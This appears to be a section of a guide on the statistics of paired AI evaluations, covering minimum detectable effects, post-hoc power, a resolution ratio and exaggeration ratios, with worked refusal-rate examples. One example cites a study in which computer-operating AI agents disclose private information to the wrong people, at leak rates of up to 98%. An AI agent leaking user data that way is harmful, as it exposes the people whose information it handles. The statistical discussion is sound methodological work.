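Suppose a published evaluation compares two models on 1,000 independent prompts. Fourteen verdicts change from refused to complied, six change the other way, and the report concludes "no significant difference". A reader can check that conclusion with a short calculation.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discordance rate | 20/1,000 | 2% |
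| Observed loss | (14 − 6)/1,000 | 0.8 points |
| Exact p-value | 14 to 6 against a fair coin | 0.115 |
| 95% interval | Tango's method | −0.1 to 1.8 points |
| MDE | 2.8√(0.02/1,000) | 1.25 points |

The conclusion is accurate but easy to misread. The data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of 1.8 points. If the old model complied with 15 requests per thousand, the new one might comply with more than twice as many. The evaluation was too small for a developer who cares about a one-point loss.

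If a report omits b and c but gives the difference and a chi-squared p-value, the reader can often recover them. Here the net change is eight prompts, and a chi-squared p-value of 0.074 corresponds to z = 1.79. Since z = (b − c)/√d, where d is the number of discordant pairs, d is (8/1.79)², or 20.

Each comparison needs its own MDE, even when several use the same prompts. In Lin's audit of long-video question answering, two ways of choosing frames disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, which gave an MDE of 8.3 points. Adding evidence to the model's input changed 2.5% to 7.5% of results, so its MDE was roughly 3.1 to 5.4 points. Lin therefore considers a 3-point gain from added evidence more informative than a 3.5-point gain from changing how frames are chosen.

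It also helps to recalculate any MDE that a report states. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether 15 AI agents that operate a computer disclose private information to the wrong people. It gives an MDE of 11.7 points for 117 scenarios and attributes it to a test of two proportions. The figures match the formula for comparing one group with a fixed value, which is the source of the halving error described earlier. Two separate groups of 117 would give about 16 points. But every agent faced the same scenarios, so the correct figure depends on ψ, and 11.7 points is right only if about 20% of the verdicts changed from one agent to the other.

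Calculations from b, c and n can't reveal a biased grader, related prompts or unreported comparisons, so a reader should check for these before giving much weight to a small p-value.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

Some researchers defend a non-significant result in their report by calculating the test's power afterwards, assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. For a 14-to-6 split, this "observed power" is about 43%. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this number depends only on the p-value and α, so it doesn't help interpret the result.

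The table shows the relation for a two-sided test at the 5% level, with Kotawala's resolution ratio alongside.

| p-value | Observed power | Resolution ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 1.4 |

A non-significant result in this test therefore always comes with low observed power. This means observed power can't be used to argue that a non-significant result is evidence of no effect because the test had high power. Among non-significant results, higher observed power means a smaller p-value and so stronger evidence against equality.

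Goel and Gurevych report power of at least 99.7% at the observed effects for their four main comparisons. One compares the agents with the lowest and highest leak rates, 14% and 98%, a gap too wide to need a power calculation. Another concerns Claude Opus 4.7, whose leak rate rose from 14% when it read a text description of the apps to 43% when it operated them. The power reported for that rise matches a calculation with 50 runs, but the 43% comes from the 14 runs in which the agent attempted the task. Comparing those 14 runs with the original 117 gives observed power of about 65%. The researchers caution readers about the small counts, which are more informative than the power figure.

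Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating the MDE of a finished study as an upper limit on the true effect. The MDE describes only what the design could detect, so the range of effects compatible with the results has to come from the interval. In the 14-to-6 example, the MDE is 1.25 points, but the interval extends to 1.8. A true loss of 1.5 points is therefore compatible with the data, even though the test would have had about 92% power to detect it.

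A power calculation made after the data arrive can be legitimate, depending on where the effect size comes from. For example, it is legitimate to calculate a finished evaluation's power to detect a one-point difference if one point matters for reasons outside the data. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that statisticians often treat power analysis as always desirable before a study and suspect afterwards. UT Austin's *Common Misteaks* allows that some retrospective calculations may help in planning a future study, but not in describing the power of the study that supplied the numbers.

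### What the resolution ratio adds

Kotawala's resolution ratio is q = n/N*, where n is the number of prompts tested and N* is the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A gap counts as resolved when q reaches one. For 14 against 6 in 1,000 prompts, N* is about 2,450 and q is 0.41, so the gap is unresolved.

For a single comparison, q only restates the p-value, but it is easier to interpret because it shows how many more prompts are needed. A q of 0.41, for example, means that confirming a gap of this size would take about two and a half times as many prompts. An evaluator can also adjust q easily by multiplying N* by a design effect or by the factor by which a correction increases the required sample size. q is most useful for summarising how many gaps in a whole leaderboard survive those adjustments.

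A reader can't tell from a low q whether the evaluation is small or the two models really are equal. Two of Kotawala's unresolved comparisons illustrate this. One pairs the models ranked third and fourth on MMLU-Pro, and the other pairs gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of science questions.

| Comparison | b and c | n | Difference | 95% interval | MDE | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
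| MMLU-Pro, third and fourth | 32 and 20 | 12,032 | 0.10 points | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0.17 points | 0.35 |
| Science questions | 98 and 94 | 1,172 | 0.34 points | −2.0 to 2.7 | 3.3 points | 0.01 |

The first comparison is very precise and shows that the two models are nearly tied. The second is consistent with a gap of more than two points. Both count as unresolved, because N* grows without limit as the observed gap approaches zero. N* is also a noisy estimate for close pairs. When Kotawala resampled the seven closest pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the range for N* included the actual number of questions in three of them.

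### Why significant results from weak tests overstate the effect

A test with low power finds a significant difference only when chance has made the observed difference unusually large. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) measure this with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. For a normally distributed estimate with 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and below about 10% a significant estimate may well have the wrong sign.

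Their example is a study that found an eight-percentage-point difference in the share of daughters between attractive parents and other parents. Earlier research suggested that any true difference was well under one point. Even if it were one point, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

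The plan above should produce about 17 discordant pairs in each cell. By the same calculation, a cell with 17 needs a split of at least 13 to 4 to be significant at the 5% level, and at least 16 to 1 at the 0.05/24 level.

| True split | Power at 0.05 | Exaggeration ratio | Power at 0.05/24 | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 13% | 2.9 | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| 67 to 33 | 28% | 1.8 | 1% | 2.7 |
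| 77 to 23 | 65% | 1.2 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 90 to 10 | 98% | 1.0 | 48% | 1.2 |

In the plan, a one-point loss at ψ = 3% means the changed answers split 67 to 33. With 17 changes among 550 prompts, the smallest loss that can be significant is 9/550, or 1.6 points, so every significant cell overstates the true one-point loss. The average significant estimate is 1.9 points. At the corrected threshold, the smallest loss that can be significant rises to 2.7 points.

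The row for 77 to 23 matches the average split in the safety-review comparison by Garg and colleagues. With 199 prompts and 17 changes, a cell could meet the strictest Holm threshold only if refusals rose by at least 7.5 points, but the average rise was 4.6 points. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes this exaggeration worse, so a report that gives estimates only for significant cells will usually overstate the effects.

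Calculating the ratio requires an assumed value for the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that this value should come from outside the study. Using the observed estimate would carry its exaggeration into the calculation. In a factorial evaluation, the difference pooled across cells is a reasonable starting point for the assumed effect in a single cell, if the effect doesn't vary much between cells.

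Lakens doubts that these calculations should be routine. He and his colleagues consider the wrong-sign rate conceptually incoherent and suggest teaching researchers about critical effect sizes, the smallest observed effects that can reach significance. Gelman replies that he still recommends regular use of the calculations to people who select results by significance, though he rarely does so himself. For a safety evaluation, the critical effect size is easier to publish because it can be calculated from d, n and α alone. If it is larger than any plausible effect, a significant result must overstate the true effect. This would happen with a critical effect size of 2.7 points and a system prompt expected to lower the score by about one point.
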